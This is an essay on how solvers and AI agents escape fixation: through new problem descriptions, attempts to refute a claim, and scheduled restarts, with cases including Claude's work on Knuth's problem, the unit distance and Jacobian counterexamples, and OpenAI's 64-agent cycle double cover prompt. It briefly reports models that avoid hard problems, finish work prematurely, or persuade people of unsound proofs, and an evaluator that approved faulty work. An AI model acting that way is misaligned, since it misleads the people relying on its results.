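| 3–5 | Build one tour that snakes through a flat grid, then through a solid one | The tour worked, but Claude could not divide the remaining arrows into two more |
| 6–14 | Several others, including special choices on one slice of the grid | Nothing promising |
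| 15–20 | Sort the points into m layers and choose a rule for each | Searches found solutions for m = 3 and m = 4 |
| 21–25 | Keep the layers, and use a snaking pattern in most of them | Large searches found more solutions but no general rule |
| 26–29 | Drop the layers, and rotate one snaking tour to get the other two | A near miss, then a proof that this approach could not work |
| 30–31 | Return to the layers and study the solution from exploration 20 | A recipe for odd m |

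Several of Pólya's moves appear here. The flat grid was an auxiliary problem, and the searches for m = 3 and m = 4 were special cases. In the first description, even m = 3 allows 6²⁷ combinations, or about 10²¹. With the problem described in layers, a search solved m = 3 in a tenth of a second.

The near miss at exploration 27 shows why a solver can't easily tell a good description from a bad one. For every m from 3 to 9, each rotated tour visited all the points, and the tours conflicted at only 3(m − 1) of them, or 24 of 729 when m = 9. By any measure of progress, this was the best attempt so far, but two explorations later Claude proved that the approach could not repair the conflicts.

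Even the right description didn't produce the recipe by itself. At exploration 30, Claude noticed that the choice within each layer of the old solution depended on only one of a point's coordinates. Knuth later found that 760 of the 4,554 solutions for m = 3, about one in six, become a recipe that works for every odd m if each choice is described only by whether the layer number and two of the coordinates are 0, m − 1 or something in between. Claude had a solution for m = 3 by exploration 18, so from then on it probably needed a better way of reading its solutions more than a larger search.

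The proof also shows why the recipe is limited to odd m. In one part of a tour, a coordinate goes up by 2 each time the tour returns to the first layer, with the count wrapping from m − 1 to 0. With m = 5, the coordinate takes the values 0, 2, 4, 1, 3, which is all of them. With m = 6, it goes 0, 2, 4 and back to 0, so it never reaches 1, 3 or 5.

Claude's partial construction for even m still used layers, much as Luchins's volunteers kept to their old rule, but it isn't clear that the layers were the mistake. The first program that worked for even m, which Ho obtained from another model, followed a far more complicated pattern than the recipe for odd m, so the even case may be harder. However, Keston Aquino-Michaels found a considerably simpler construction by working with both GPT and Claude and letting them share data.

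### Prompts that ask for unusual ideas

Claude changed its descriptions without being specifically told to. Several researchers have tested whether a prompt can push a model away from its usual ideas. In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave five models 81 short design tasks, such as devising an irrigation system or a political campaign message, and combined each task with 25 prompts. Two prompts simply asked for many creative solutions, and most of the others followed methods that designers use to escape familiar ideas.

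Software converted each idea into a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. It scored each idea's novelty, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the distance to the nearest idea that the plain requests had produced.

| Prompt | Ideas per answer | Average novelty | Average novelty of the top five ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, first wording | 24.2 | 0.468 | 0.586 |
| Plain request, second wording | 19.2 | 0.474 | 0.571 |
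| Weakest design-thinking prompt, which starts from users' needs | 13.9 | 0.464 | 0.551 |
| Best brainstorming prompt | 30.3 | 0.498 | 0.616 |
| Best prompt written specially for language models | 23.6 | 0.525 | 0.633 |
| Best prompt based on TRIZ, a method for engineers | 9.3 | 0.542 | 0.597 |

The TRIZ prompt has the highest average novelty, but it produced far fewer ideas, and its top five were barely more novel than those from a plain request. The best prompt written for language models allows a fairer comparison because it produced about as many ideas as the first plain request. It raised average novelty by 12% and the novelty of the top five by 8%. Carichon and colleagues report very small p-values for some of the methods, but with thousands of answers even a slight difference can be statistically significant. They give no standardised effect size like the d used in research on breaks.

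The measure also gives higher scores to any prompt that differs from the plain requests, because it defines novelty as distance from their results. A second measure reduces this bias by comparing each idea with those from all 25 prompts. The best prompt for language models scored 0.294 on the second measure and the plain requests scored about 0.236, so the improvement seems real.

Elaborate methods helped little. Some design-thinking prompts did no better than a plain request, although the paper's main text states that every method outperformed one. The prompts that worked well for language models were short and asked for ideas beyond the obvious answers or outside the usual categories. Adding a surprising adjective to the task description also increased novelty, though the ideas within each answer became more alike.

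None of this stopped the models from producing similar ideas. Whichever company had made the model, its ideas leaned heavily towards digital technology. A single prompt can steer every model away from the most obvious ideas without making their ideas differ much from one another.

Deng and colleagues had more success by giving each session a different starting point. They asked GPT-4o for fitness product ideas and assigned each session the persona of an ordinary person, such as a college student who loves Zumba. The ideas varied more between sessions, but fixation within each session increased because the persona stayed in the context and influenced every idea. They reduced this fixation by having the model write short titles first, revise them to be more different from one another, and then describe the products. With both changes, the model's ideas were more diverse than those of human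 participants.

They also used a different measure, which sorts ideas by meaning. Distances like those in *IDEAFix* can be misleading. In their examples, two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of only 0.37, while a model's smart kettlebell and smart jump rope scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors and an app.

These experiments measured variety on tasks with no right answer, so they can't show that such prompts help a model that is stuck on a proof or a bug. But they suggest changing the description at each restart instead of only adding the same request for originality every time. For example, one attempt could begin with the smallest case, and another could work backwards from the goal.

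## Trying to prove the opposite claim

Describing a problem in a new way doesn't change the goal. If the claim is false, no description will lead to a proof, and the solver has to try to refute it instead. A solver whose proofs keep failing can't easily tell whether the claim is false or just hard to prove. Trying to refute it can help in either case, because the obstacle to a refutation is often a good starting point for a proof, and vice versa.

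### Turning an obstacle into a question

The solver alternates between trying to prove the claim and trying to refute it. On reaching a step in the proof that they can't justify, the solver tries to build an example in which that step fails. If the example exists, it may refute the claim. If something rules the example out, the solver can use that fact to repair the proof.

The formula n² + n + 41 gives 41, 43, 47, 53 and 61 for n = 0 to 4, all of them prime. A solver trying to prove that it gives a prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards might try to show that no smaller prime ever divides the value, which equals n(n + 1) + 41. Either n or n + 1 is even, so n(n + 1) is even and the value is odd, which rules out 2. Dividing n(n + 1) by 3 leaves a remainder of 0 or 2, and dividing 41 by 3 leaves 2, so the value is never a multiple of 3. Similar checks rule out every other prime up to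 37, but the check for 41 fails. The solver then looks for an n that makes 41 a factor. This happens whenever 41 divides n(n + 1). The first such n above zero is 40, where the value is 40 · 41 + 41 = 41², which is not prime.

The failed proof still shows that the formula gives 40 primes in a row, from n = 0 to n = 39, before it fails. A number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root. Over this range the value is at most 1,601, which is less than 41², so any value that wasn't prime would have a prime factor below 41, and the solver has already ruled those out. Someone who only tested values would probably have been convinced long before n = 39 that the formula always gives primes.

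A failed search for a counterexample can also turn into a proof. Suppose the claim is that any six people include three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. To refute it, a solver tries to design a party with no such trio. This works for five guests if they sit in a circle and each knows only the two neighbours. With six guests, any one of them, say Ann, must know at least three of the others or be a stranger to at least three. Say she knows Bob, Carol and Dan. No two of them can know each other, because they would form a trio with Ann, but then the three of them are all strangers. The other case works the same way, so this obstacle rules out every possible counterexample and therefore proves the claim.

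Ronald Graham, Donald Knuth and Oren Patashnik recommend trying to refute a claim first in their textbook *Concrete Mathematics*, which John D. Cook quotes on his blog. They point out that one counterexample is enough and that looking for faults stimulates ideas. In a comment on the post, a reader describes how researchers alternate between proof and refutation. If a proof fails when some quantity A grows large, they look for a counterexample with a large A. If they can repair the proof except when B is large too, the counterexample needs both, and so on. Another commenter objects that refuting isn't always easier. A single working machine proves that some machine can do a task, but refuting that claim requires showing that every machine fails. The commenter suggests looking first for whichever single example would settle the question instead.

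The philosopher Imre Lakatos made this alternation the subject of *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), a dialogue set in an imaginary classroom. The class discusses Euler's formula, which states that a solid's corners minus its edges plus its faces equal 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The proof begins by removing one face and stretching the rest flat. But a picture frame with 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces gives 0, and its hole prevents it from being stretched flat in this way. So the frame refutes the formula and also shows which step of the proof relied on a hidden assumption. Lakatos distinguishes a counterexample to the claim from a counterexample to one step of its proof. If only a step is false, the solver should repair the proof and keep the claim.

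### Why people test the side they believe

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and trust evidence that fits what one already believes. In a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, 29 students had to discover a rule for sets of three numbers, knowing only that 2, 4, 6 obeyed it. They could propose other sets and learn whether those obeyed it too. Many guessed something like "numbers going up by two", tried 8, 10, 12, and were told that it fitted. The rule was any three increasing numbers. A test that broke their guess, such as 1, 2, 10, would have exposed the mistake, because it also fitted the rule. Only six students found the rule without first announcing a wrong one.

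In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested whether considering the opposite possibility reduces bias. In their first experiment, students who supported or opposed the death penalty read about two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Students who got no instruction about bias found the study on their own side more convincing and became more certain of their view. Asking a second group to be fair and unbiased did little to change this. A third group had to ask at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result, and this corrected the bias much better. In the second experiment, people chose interview questions to test an impression of somebody's personality, and making them think of the opposite personality again worked better than asking them to be fair.

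Later research supports the remedy but also shows that it can backfire. In 2000, Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer asked car experts to value a used car after mentioning a high or a low price. The experts' estimates shifted towards that price, but less so when they first had to give reasons why it might be wrong. In 2002, Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker asked people to think of ten ways an event could have turned out differently. These people became more inclined to see the real outcome as inevitable, apparently because ten were hard to find. A half-hearted search for a counterexample may likewise leave the solver more confident than before.

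These experiments mostly concern judgement, but a variation on Wason's puzzle comes closer to problem solving. In 1980, Ryan Tweney and colleagues found that telling people to try to disprove their guesses didn't make them more successful. Asking for two rules helped a great deal, with one rule for sets called DAX and another for sets called MED, which covered everything that wasn't DAX. People seem to explore the opposite properly when it's a goal of its own, and not just a reason to doubt their first idea.

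### The unit distance conjecture

OpenAI's model made a successful opposite attempt on the unit distance problem, which is about pairs of points exactly one unit apart. As OpenAI (2026) explains, n points in a line give n − 1 such pairs, and an ordinary square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* gives an example with neighbouring points 1/5 apart. Because 3² + 4² = 5², a point can then reach others one unit away along diagonals as well as straight lines, and it has 12 such partners instead of 4. With the best spacing for each size of grid, the number of pairs grows like

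n^(1 + C / log log n),

where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that it must do so for any arrangement, so that nothing could beat the grid by much. The best limit that anyone had proved was far higher, at about n^(4/3).

People had good reasons to believe Erdős. Nobody had improved on the grid in decades, and in 2023 three mathematicians proved the conjecture for almost every other way of defining distance in the plane. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, gives another reason in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues), which collects reflections on the result. The conjecture implies a related one about distinct distances, which mathematicians had since proved, so he expected the unit distance conjecture to be true as well. Erdős offered $500 for a proof or a disproof, but Thomas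 Bloom thinks most of the effort went into trying to prove it.

According to Scientific American, the OpenAI team asked the model whether Erdős was right, which left it free to look for a proof or a disproof. Arul Shankar, a number theorist who read the chain of thought, reports that a significant majority of it consists of attempts to build a counterexample. One passage that Alon and colleagues quote resembles the step from a failed check to n = 40. The best arrangements can in principle be built from algebraic numbers, which are solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients, but the degree of those equations may be enormous. The high degree looks like a nuisance, but the chain of thought goes on to treat it as a possible source of counterexamples.

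Outside experts saw only an edited chain of thought from a successful run, which can't show why the model chose this direction. Shankar suggests some combination of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a predisposition towards constructions. If the predisposition was the main cause, the model may have had no particular reason to doubt Erdős, and its habit of building examples happened to suit the problem. Understanding AI reports that the model solved the problem only about half the time, even with the largest budget OpenAI tested. It would be useful to know whether the failed runs spent more of their effort on a proof.

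The construction generalises Erdős's grid. His grid consists of the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole and i is the square root of −1. The model used richer number systems, in which each number can be drawn as a point with f coordinates, every coordinate being itself a point in a plane. The numbers form a grid in a space of 2f dimensions. Some steps from one grid point to another have length 1 in all f planes at once. Take the grid points inside a bounded region and keep just one coordinate of each, and every such step becomes a pair of points in the plane that are one unit apart. In the simplified proof by Alon and colleagues, this gives n ≤ Aᶠ points and at least ½Bᶠ pairs, where B is larger than A and both stay fixed as f grows. Up to the factor of ½, the number of pairs is therefore at least

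n^(log B / log A),

with an exponent that stays above 1. The difficulty is to find suitable number systems for ever larger f. The model took them from infinite class field towers, a known subject in algebraic number theory.

Will Sawin has since shown that the exponent can be 1.014. The factor n^0.014 doesn't reach 2 until n is about 3 × 10²¹, so nobody would have found the improvement by drawing points. An arrangement shown in Understanding AI, built in a similar way, has 1,345 points and 5,916 unit distances, fewer than the 7,632 in a square grid of 1,296 points. A solver who started with small examples, as Pólya advised, would have become more confident that Erdős was right.

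### How much the direction mattered

Gowers tries to measure the difficulty of a proof by the hints that an expert would need to find it. His first hint for this problem is to look for a counterexample. He argues that this hint is worth more than one bit of information to somebody who believes the conjecture, even though it only chooses between two directions. In information theory, learning something you had given probability p is worth log₂(1/p) bits, which is 1 bit when p is 50% and 4.3 bits when p is 5%. Gowers doesn't put a figure on his own belief, but he had thought about the problem a little and it had never occurred to him to try to disprove it.

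Gowers's next hint is to generalise the best-known construction. Sawin suggested another, which is to use number systems of increasing degree while keeping the relevant primes bounded. Sawin thought that even with these hints, the rest might not be a mere exercise. But Gowers suspects that the list is short compared with what an expert would have needed for the proof about distinct distances.

Bloom lists four conditions that a good mathematician would have had to meet:

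- spending significant time on the problem
- seriously trying to disprove the conjecture
- believing that other number systems were worth exploring at length
- knowing enough class field theory to see that existing results could finish the job

Willingness to try the opposite is only one of the four conditions. Suppose, for illustration, that one mathematician in ten meets each condition, independently of the others. Then one in 10,000 meets all four. If every mathematician had tried to disprove the conjecture, still only one in 1,000 would have met all four.

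Daniel Litt proposes two explanations for why experts miss a short answer to a problem like this one. They may have anchored on a poor approach or on a wrong belief about whether the claim is true, or the solution may need ideas from a field that most of them don't know. Melanie Matchett Wood puts more weight on belief. She thinks that if the experts who wrote the reflections had met a month earlier to look for a counterexample, and had spent as much time on it as they spent reading the solution, they would have found one. Nobody can test this now that the experts have seen the answer. The meeting would also have changed more than the direction of the search, because it would have brought in number theorists, some of whom, including Wood, had never heard of the problem.

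Jacob Tsimerman's experience is better evidence because, on a colleague's suggestion, he had looked for a counterexample using number systems of bounded degree. He made no progress. He thought of increasing the degree but found the prospect frightening, since such constructions take a lot of time and often fail. Sawin explains why the early results would have discouraged anyone. In any one fixed number system, the natural method gives exactly Erdős's old bound, so nothing suggests that the choice of system matters. The improvement appears only when the degree grows without limit. A model that can produce hundreds of pages of reasoning on an unpromising idea has an advantage here.

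Trying to disprove the conjecture was necessary, because a false claim can't be proved, but Tsimerman's attempt shows that it wasn't sufficient. To measure how much the choice of direction mattered, someone could run one model many times with the same budget, asking it to prove the conjecture in some runs, disprove it in others, and choose between the two in the rest. Understanding AI mentions a somewhat similar case, in which the mathematician Xiao Ma found that GPT-5.5, a model already available to the public, could also disprove the conjecture if given a small hint. A hint can evidently make up for a weaker model, but the result doesn't show how much a hint about direction alone would help.

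### The Jacobian conjecture

Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic and Harvard University, used the model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to another famous conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture. He announced it in July 2026. The conjecture is about maps that use only polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map can be reversed near every point. The conjecture was that the map can then be reversed everywhere.

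The counterexample is a map in three variables, written out in full in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on Terence Tao's blog What's new. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so you can't tell from the output which point it came from. The check is short, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz soon confirmed it by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

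Finding the map was much harder than checking it. For a map of this degree, 1,329 coefficients of the determinant must be zero, while three general polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients between them. The post concludes that brute force was very unlikely to find it. Mathematicians later found a simpler explanation of the map as a disguised form of multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. The product is a cubic, and a cubic with three different roots can be split into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, so the map sends three points to the same place. The conjecture remains open for two variables.

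Ramos and colleagues report that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. In *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recalls talking to an Akhil, apparently the same person, who had just obtained a counterexample to a question posed by Alexander Grothendieck. Buzzard remarked that machines seemed to be getting very good at counterexamples and suggested the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, as a target. If many people chose targets this way, the summer of 2026 would have brought a run of counterexamples even if the models were equally good at proofs.

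### Whether AI is mainly good at counterexamples

In August 2026, there was a strong impression that AI was especially good at finding counterexamples. *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) noted that almost all the most famous problems language models had solved were settled by counterexamples. Also that month, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (Schneier on Security, 2026) sorted AI's advances into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. Later counts don't support the idea that AI specialises in counterexamples. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined a large release of results by OpenAI.

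| Results | Share that were counterexamples |
|---|---|
| By AI, among the 300 most-mentioned problems (djbinder) | About a fifth |
| By people over the past decade, among the same problems (djbinder) | About a quarter |
| By OpenAI's model in October 2026, on 372 problems (Leech and colleagues) | 21% (78) |

Some of the most famous recent results are also proofs, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge obtained with internal Claude models in November. The earlier impression came from a few well-known cases.

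The counts depend on what qualifies as a counterexample, which Gowers shows is harder to define than it looks. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every large enough odd number is a sum of three primes. Formally, he showed that there is a threshold N beyond which this always holds, which refutes the claim that every N has an exception beyond it. Nobody would call his theorem a counterexample, because the work was in the argument about large numbers, not in searching for N. OpenAI's release also includes difficult cases, such as the result that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The answer is negative, but the proof has to rule out every possible algorithm.

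The shares also don't show how good a solver is at proving or at refuting. If 100 of 1,000 open conjectures are false, and a model refutes 20 of the false ones and proves 80 of the true ones, a fifth of its results are counterexamples. But it has settled 20% of the false conjectures and only 9% of the true ones. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, and nobody knows how many of those claims are false. djbinder's comparison with people is more useful because it uses the same list for both, though people had settled some of the problems before the models began.

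When a solver is stuck on a proof, a reasonable first guess is that the answer will turn out to be a counterexample a fifth to a quarter of the time. The guess should then be adjusted for the claim, since an old conjecture that has passed many serious tests deserves more trust than a lemma someone has just proposed.

### Programs that try both sides

A program that searches for formal proofs can attempt a statement and its negation at the same time. The Chinese company DeepSeek built this into DeepSeek-Prover in 2024. A language model had translated many problems into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. At least a fifth of the translations were still wrong after filtering, and a prover could waste its whole search budget trying to prove a statement that a bad translation had made false. So the researchers searched for a proof and a disproof together and stopped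 both when either succeeded. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, from the same year, also trained by proving or disproving millions of statements.

This is useful, but the two searches run separately until one succeeds. They lose the benefit of Lakatos's method, in which the failure of one attempt guides the other.

Hard problems remain hard even when a program can choose whether to prove or disprove a claim. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open conjectures of Erdős to prove or disprove in Lean, with a budget of $300 for each problem. GPT-6 Astra settled two of them (3%), and the other four systems settled none. The test also provides a record of the failures, which the famous successes lack.

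A solver can also try to refute a single step. *Thinking Like a Mathematician* (2026) describes a workflow that works backwards from the goal and looks for a counterexample to a promising shortcut. Little is lost if the shortcut fails, and the refutation may show what the right argument needs. In one case, it showed that the shortcut counted the wrong objects, and a new proof of a known result could start from there. The researchers chose which ten of Erdős's problems to try, so the work illustrates the method but doesn't establish its success rate.

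### Dividing the effort

Spending a small, fixed share of effort on the opposite claim delays a proof only slightly and protects a solver who is trying to prove something false. If a solver spends a tenth of the time on refutation, proving a true claim takes about 11% longer. Refuting a false claim takes ten times as long as it would with full attention, but a solver who only tried to prove it would never refute it. These figures ignore any help that one attempt gives the other, so alternating should do somewhat better.

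A solver with a rough idea of the odds can be more precise. At any moment, the next hour is best spent on the side with the larger of

P(claim true) × r and P(claim false) × s,

where r is the chance per hour of finding a proof if the claim is true, and s is the chance per hour of finding a counterexample if it is false. Suppose the solver is 90% sure of the claim, r is 1% and s is 5%. The products are 0.9% and 0.5%, so the solver should begin with the proof. But every failed hour is slight evidence against the claim. After about 59 hours the products are equal, and from then on about one hour in six should go to refutation. At that point the solver should still be 83% sure that the claim is true. It makes sense to look for a counterexample long before expecting to find one.

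The answer depends heavily on how much easier a counterexample would be to find than a proof. If it is no easier, the solver should wait about 219 hours before looking for one. If it is ten times easier, the solver should try to refute the claim first, even when 90% confident that it is true, in line with the advice in *Concrete Mathematics*. Solvers rarely know these rates. The calculation also assumes that each hour on a proof is as promising as the last. This overestimates the chances of somebody who keeps repeating the same idea, so a fixated solver has reason to switch sooner.

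A language model should probably work on the proof and the disproof in separate contexts, since a long failed proof may lead the disproof back to the same ideas. Only the obstacle should carry over from the stuck attempt, such as "the argument fails when 41 divides n(n + 1)". The answer also needs an independent check. Wood warns that an AI will often find it easier to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one, and a prompt that demands a disproof may well make this worse.

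A search that finds no counterexample should raise a solver's confidence in the claim only as much as the length of the search justifies. If s, the hourly chance of finding an existing counterexample, is 5%, a two-hour search would miss it about 90% of the time. A solver who was 90% sure of the claim before the search should be about 91% sure afterwards.

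## Building restarts into agents and training models to use them

When an agent works for hours, the user, the harness around the model, or the model itself has to decide when to start over. The user knows what the task is for but can only step in while watching. The harness can monitor the whole run, but it mostly detects outward signs of trouble, such as repeated text. The model can evaluate the reasoning itself, but it does so while reading the context that may have misled it.

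### When the user decides

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, leaves many restarts to the user. In its guide, Anthropic advises users who have corrected Claude twice on the same issue without success to clear the context and write a better prompt that includes what they have learned. Anthropic says this almost always works better than carrying on, but gives no figures. The advice fits Laban and colleagues' results on restating a task in a new conversation, though the limit of two corrections is a rule of thumb.

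Clearing the conversation doesn't undo the agent's changes to files, so a new session can inherit the old mistake through the code. Claude Code therefore saves a checkpoint at every prompt, and the user can restore the conversation, the code or both. If the user restores only the code, the failed reasoning stays in the context, where it may cause contextual drag. Restoring only the conversation removes that reasoning but keeps the code changes. Checkpoints don't cover changes the agent made by running shell commands, so they can't recover a database that it emptied that way.

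A user can also plan a restart before anything goes wrong. Anthropic suggests having Claude interview the user about a large feature and write a specification, then opening a new session to build the feature. The specification serves as a hand-off note, and because it is written before the first attempt, it can't include a failed attempt.

### Ending one session and opening the next

A harness can restart an agent without anyone watching. In Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025), engineers described a loop for building software over many sessions, which two of the company's staff also presented in a talk for AI Engineer (2026). It works roughly as follows:

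1. A first agent turns the user's request into a list of features. It also sets up a code repository and a script that starts the program.
2. The harness opens a session with an empty context. A coding agent reads the list, a progress file and the history of changes, and checks that the program runs.
3. The agent chooses one unfinished feature, builds it and tests it.
4. It saves the code and updates the progress file for whoever comes next.
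5. The harness closes the session and returns to step 2, until no features remain.

The restart in step 5 happens on schedule, whether or not the agent is stuck. It removes the agent's reasoning but keeps its code and notes, so a wrong idea can survive in either. The tests offer some protection because the next agent can run them without relying on the previous agent's account of its work.

The main alternative to a reset is compaction. When the context is nearly full, the model summarizes the earlier conversation, the harness replaces that conversation with the summary, and the same session continues. A hand-off file is also a kind of summary, so the two methods overlap, but a reset removes everything except what the agent deliberately saved, while compaction continues the old conversation in shorter form. Compaction takes less engineering, but a mistaken belief can pass from one summary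 to the next, as the Pokémon agent's did.

Both methods require deciding what to keep before anyone knows what later steps will need. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system that keeps this decision from being final by storing a complete log outside the context. The harness can fetch any part of the log, such as the events just before a particular action. If an agent discovers at step 300 that it went wrong at step 40, the record of step 39 is still available.

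### Whether newer models still need resets

Anthropic introduced these resets partly to counter what its engineers call context anxiety, in which a model finishes its work too early as it nears what it takes to be its context limit. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this so strongly that compaction alone wasn't enough. Resets solved the problem but added complexity and delay and used more tokens.

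Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, so the engineer removed the resets and ran each agent in one continuous session with compaction. In *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic calls the resets "dead weight" on that model. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also stopped requiring agents to build one feature at a time. The new harness made a music production program in about four hours for $124, and its main agent worked coherently for over two of those hours.

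So newer Claude models no longer needed full resets just to keep going, at least on these tasks. The evidence is an engineer's experience rather than a comparison of repeated runs with and without resets. But other parts of Anthropic's scaffolding have also become less necessary. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for Opus 5 and Fable 5 with no measurable loss on its coding tests. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Fable 5.2, recommends reconsidering harnesses designed for earlier models.

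None of this shows whether a strong model needs a reset after it adopts a wrong idea. The old loop restarted agents because their contexts were filling up. A model that works well in a long session may still build on a false assumption it made in the first ten minutes, and compaction may preserve that assumption.

The same engineer built a harness that does respond to unpromising work. In each run, one agent designed a web page and another scored it, for 5 to 15 rounds. After each score, the first agent had to choose between refining its design and trying an entirely different style. In a run for a Dutch art museum, it had produced a polished dark page by the ninth round. In the tenth, without having its context cleared, it scrapped the page and built a three-dimensional room with paintings on the walls and doorways to other galleries.

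The scores need as much care as the choice. When the engineer used a similar evaluator on whole programs, it at first found real faults but approved the work anyway. It became strict enough only after several rounds of changes to its prompt. The engineer also sometimes preferred a middle version of a page to the last one, so a harness that encourages changes of direction should save every version.

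### Sixty-four agents on one conjecture

A harness can also run many fresh starts at once. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had proved the roughly fifty-year-old cycle double cover conjecture, and OpenAI published the prompt. A graph is a set of points joined by edges, and a bridge is an edge whose removal would split a connected part of the graph in two. The conjecture is that every graph without a bridge has a list of cycles that covers each edge exactly twice. A cycle is a closed loop that passes through no point twice. For example, the outlines of a cube's six faces cover each edge twice, because every edge borders two faces.

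OpenAI's *Prompt used for “A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture”* let the model run up to 64 agents at once, under a root agent that directed the search. OpenAI left open how many agents should work on each strategy, but told the root agent to begin with very different approaches and not to tell most agents which one currently looked best. This protects the agents from one another's mistakes, much as majority voting does when each attempt is made without seeing the others. Agents could share ideas only after developing them far enough to expose their strengths and gaps.

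Separate contexts don't guarantee different ideas, since every agent was running the same model. So the root agent also had to keep a register of approaches, grouped by mathematical idea rather than wording. If too many agents arrived at the same idea, it had to move some of them to neglected ideas.

Work on a hard conjecture often ends in a neat reduction that proves everything except one lemma. If that lemma is as hard as the conjecture, the reduction is misleading, like Claude's near miss on Knuth's problem. Under OpenAI's rule for failed approaches, the root agent had to mark such a route as blocked and could reopen it only if someone proposed a new mechanism, invariant or construction. Greater effort or optimism was not a sufficient reason to reopen it.

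OpenAI asked for adversarial agents to check the work and gave them a list of likely errors. They had to check that each edge appeared exactly twice, that no supposed cycle used an edge more than once, that no step introduced a bridge, and that no argument assumed an equivalent form of the conjecture. Agents had to return definite results, such as lemmas or counterexamples to proposed lemmas, and the root agent had to reject progress reports and claims that a missing step was routine.

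The remaining instructions concern persistence. OpenAI told the model to assume that a proof existed, not to answer that the problem was open, and to spend at least eight hours before even thinking of returning or giving up. Assuming that a proof existed ruled out a serious attempt to disprove the conjecture. Had it been false, the agents would have used their whole budget trying to prove it. OpenAI also gave inconsistent instructions about failure, asking for the strongest proved result and the exact remaining gap if no proof survived, but elsewhere forbidding any partial result. A reusable prompt should keep the request for a partial result and drop the ban, so that the model has an honest way to stop.

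According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, the run took just under an hour, so the instruction to spend eight hours evidently didn't delay a successful answer. The run still involved a lot of work, since 64 agents working throughout would have done nearly 64 hours in total.

The graph theorist Johannes Carmesin confirms in *The cycle double cover theorem* that the proof, which takes about two pages, is correct, and several people have independently checked it in Lean. OpenAI's *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture* begins with graphs in which three edges meet at every point, because earlier work had shown that proving the conjecture for these graphs is enough. A known theorem gives each edge a nonzero label of three bits, so that the labels at every point add up to zero (with 1 + 1 = 0). The model then replaced each label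 with a pair of three-bit strings that differ by that label.

Suppose that at every point, each string appears in none or two of the three pairs. Then the edges whose pairs contain a given string form cycles, and every edge belongs to exactly two of these sets of edges. Such pairs are easy to choose around one point, but the choices at the two ends of an edge may not match. To make them all match at once, the model had to show that a certain system of linear equations always has a solution.

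In a written assessment quoted by The Decoder, Thomas Bloom says that the proof "could have been discovered in the 1980s" and traces its main ideas to a 1983 paper. He imagines that a person would have tried the natural labelling, seen the linear algebra fail and moved on, whereas the model kept trying small variations. If he is right, staying with a promising idea helped, and a policy that restarted agents too readily might have missed the proof.

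### What one success can show

The run shows that this model can solve the problem with this prompt and this much computation. It doesn't show which parts of the prompt helped, because OpenAI's paper mentions no run with a simpler prompt. The prompt includes at least six things that a plain request would not: many agents, separate approaches, a register, adversarial checks, the assumption that a proof exists and a minimum time. Any one of them might have been decisive, or the model might have found the proof without any of them.

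Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, says in Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that most of the prompt is there to make the model put in the necessary effort. This fits with other mathematicians' experience, since they have seen models avoid a problem by pointing out that people have failed to solve it. But his view is an informed opinion that only a comparison of runs could confirm.

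The success rate is also unknown. If a run like this has only a 2% chance of solving a famous problem, a company that tries 50 such problems still has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and the published prompt would look just as impressive. OpenAI later spent less than $2,000 on each of ten further results, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it did not say how many problems it had spent as much on without solving. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), an account of an earlier mathematical challenge, OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had suggested which strategies to retry and had chosen the best of a few attempts, so this was not a controlled evaluation.

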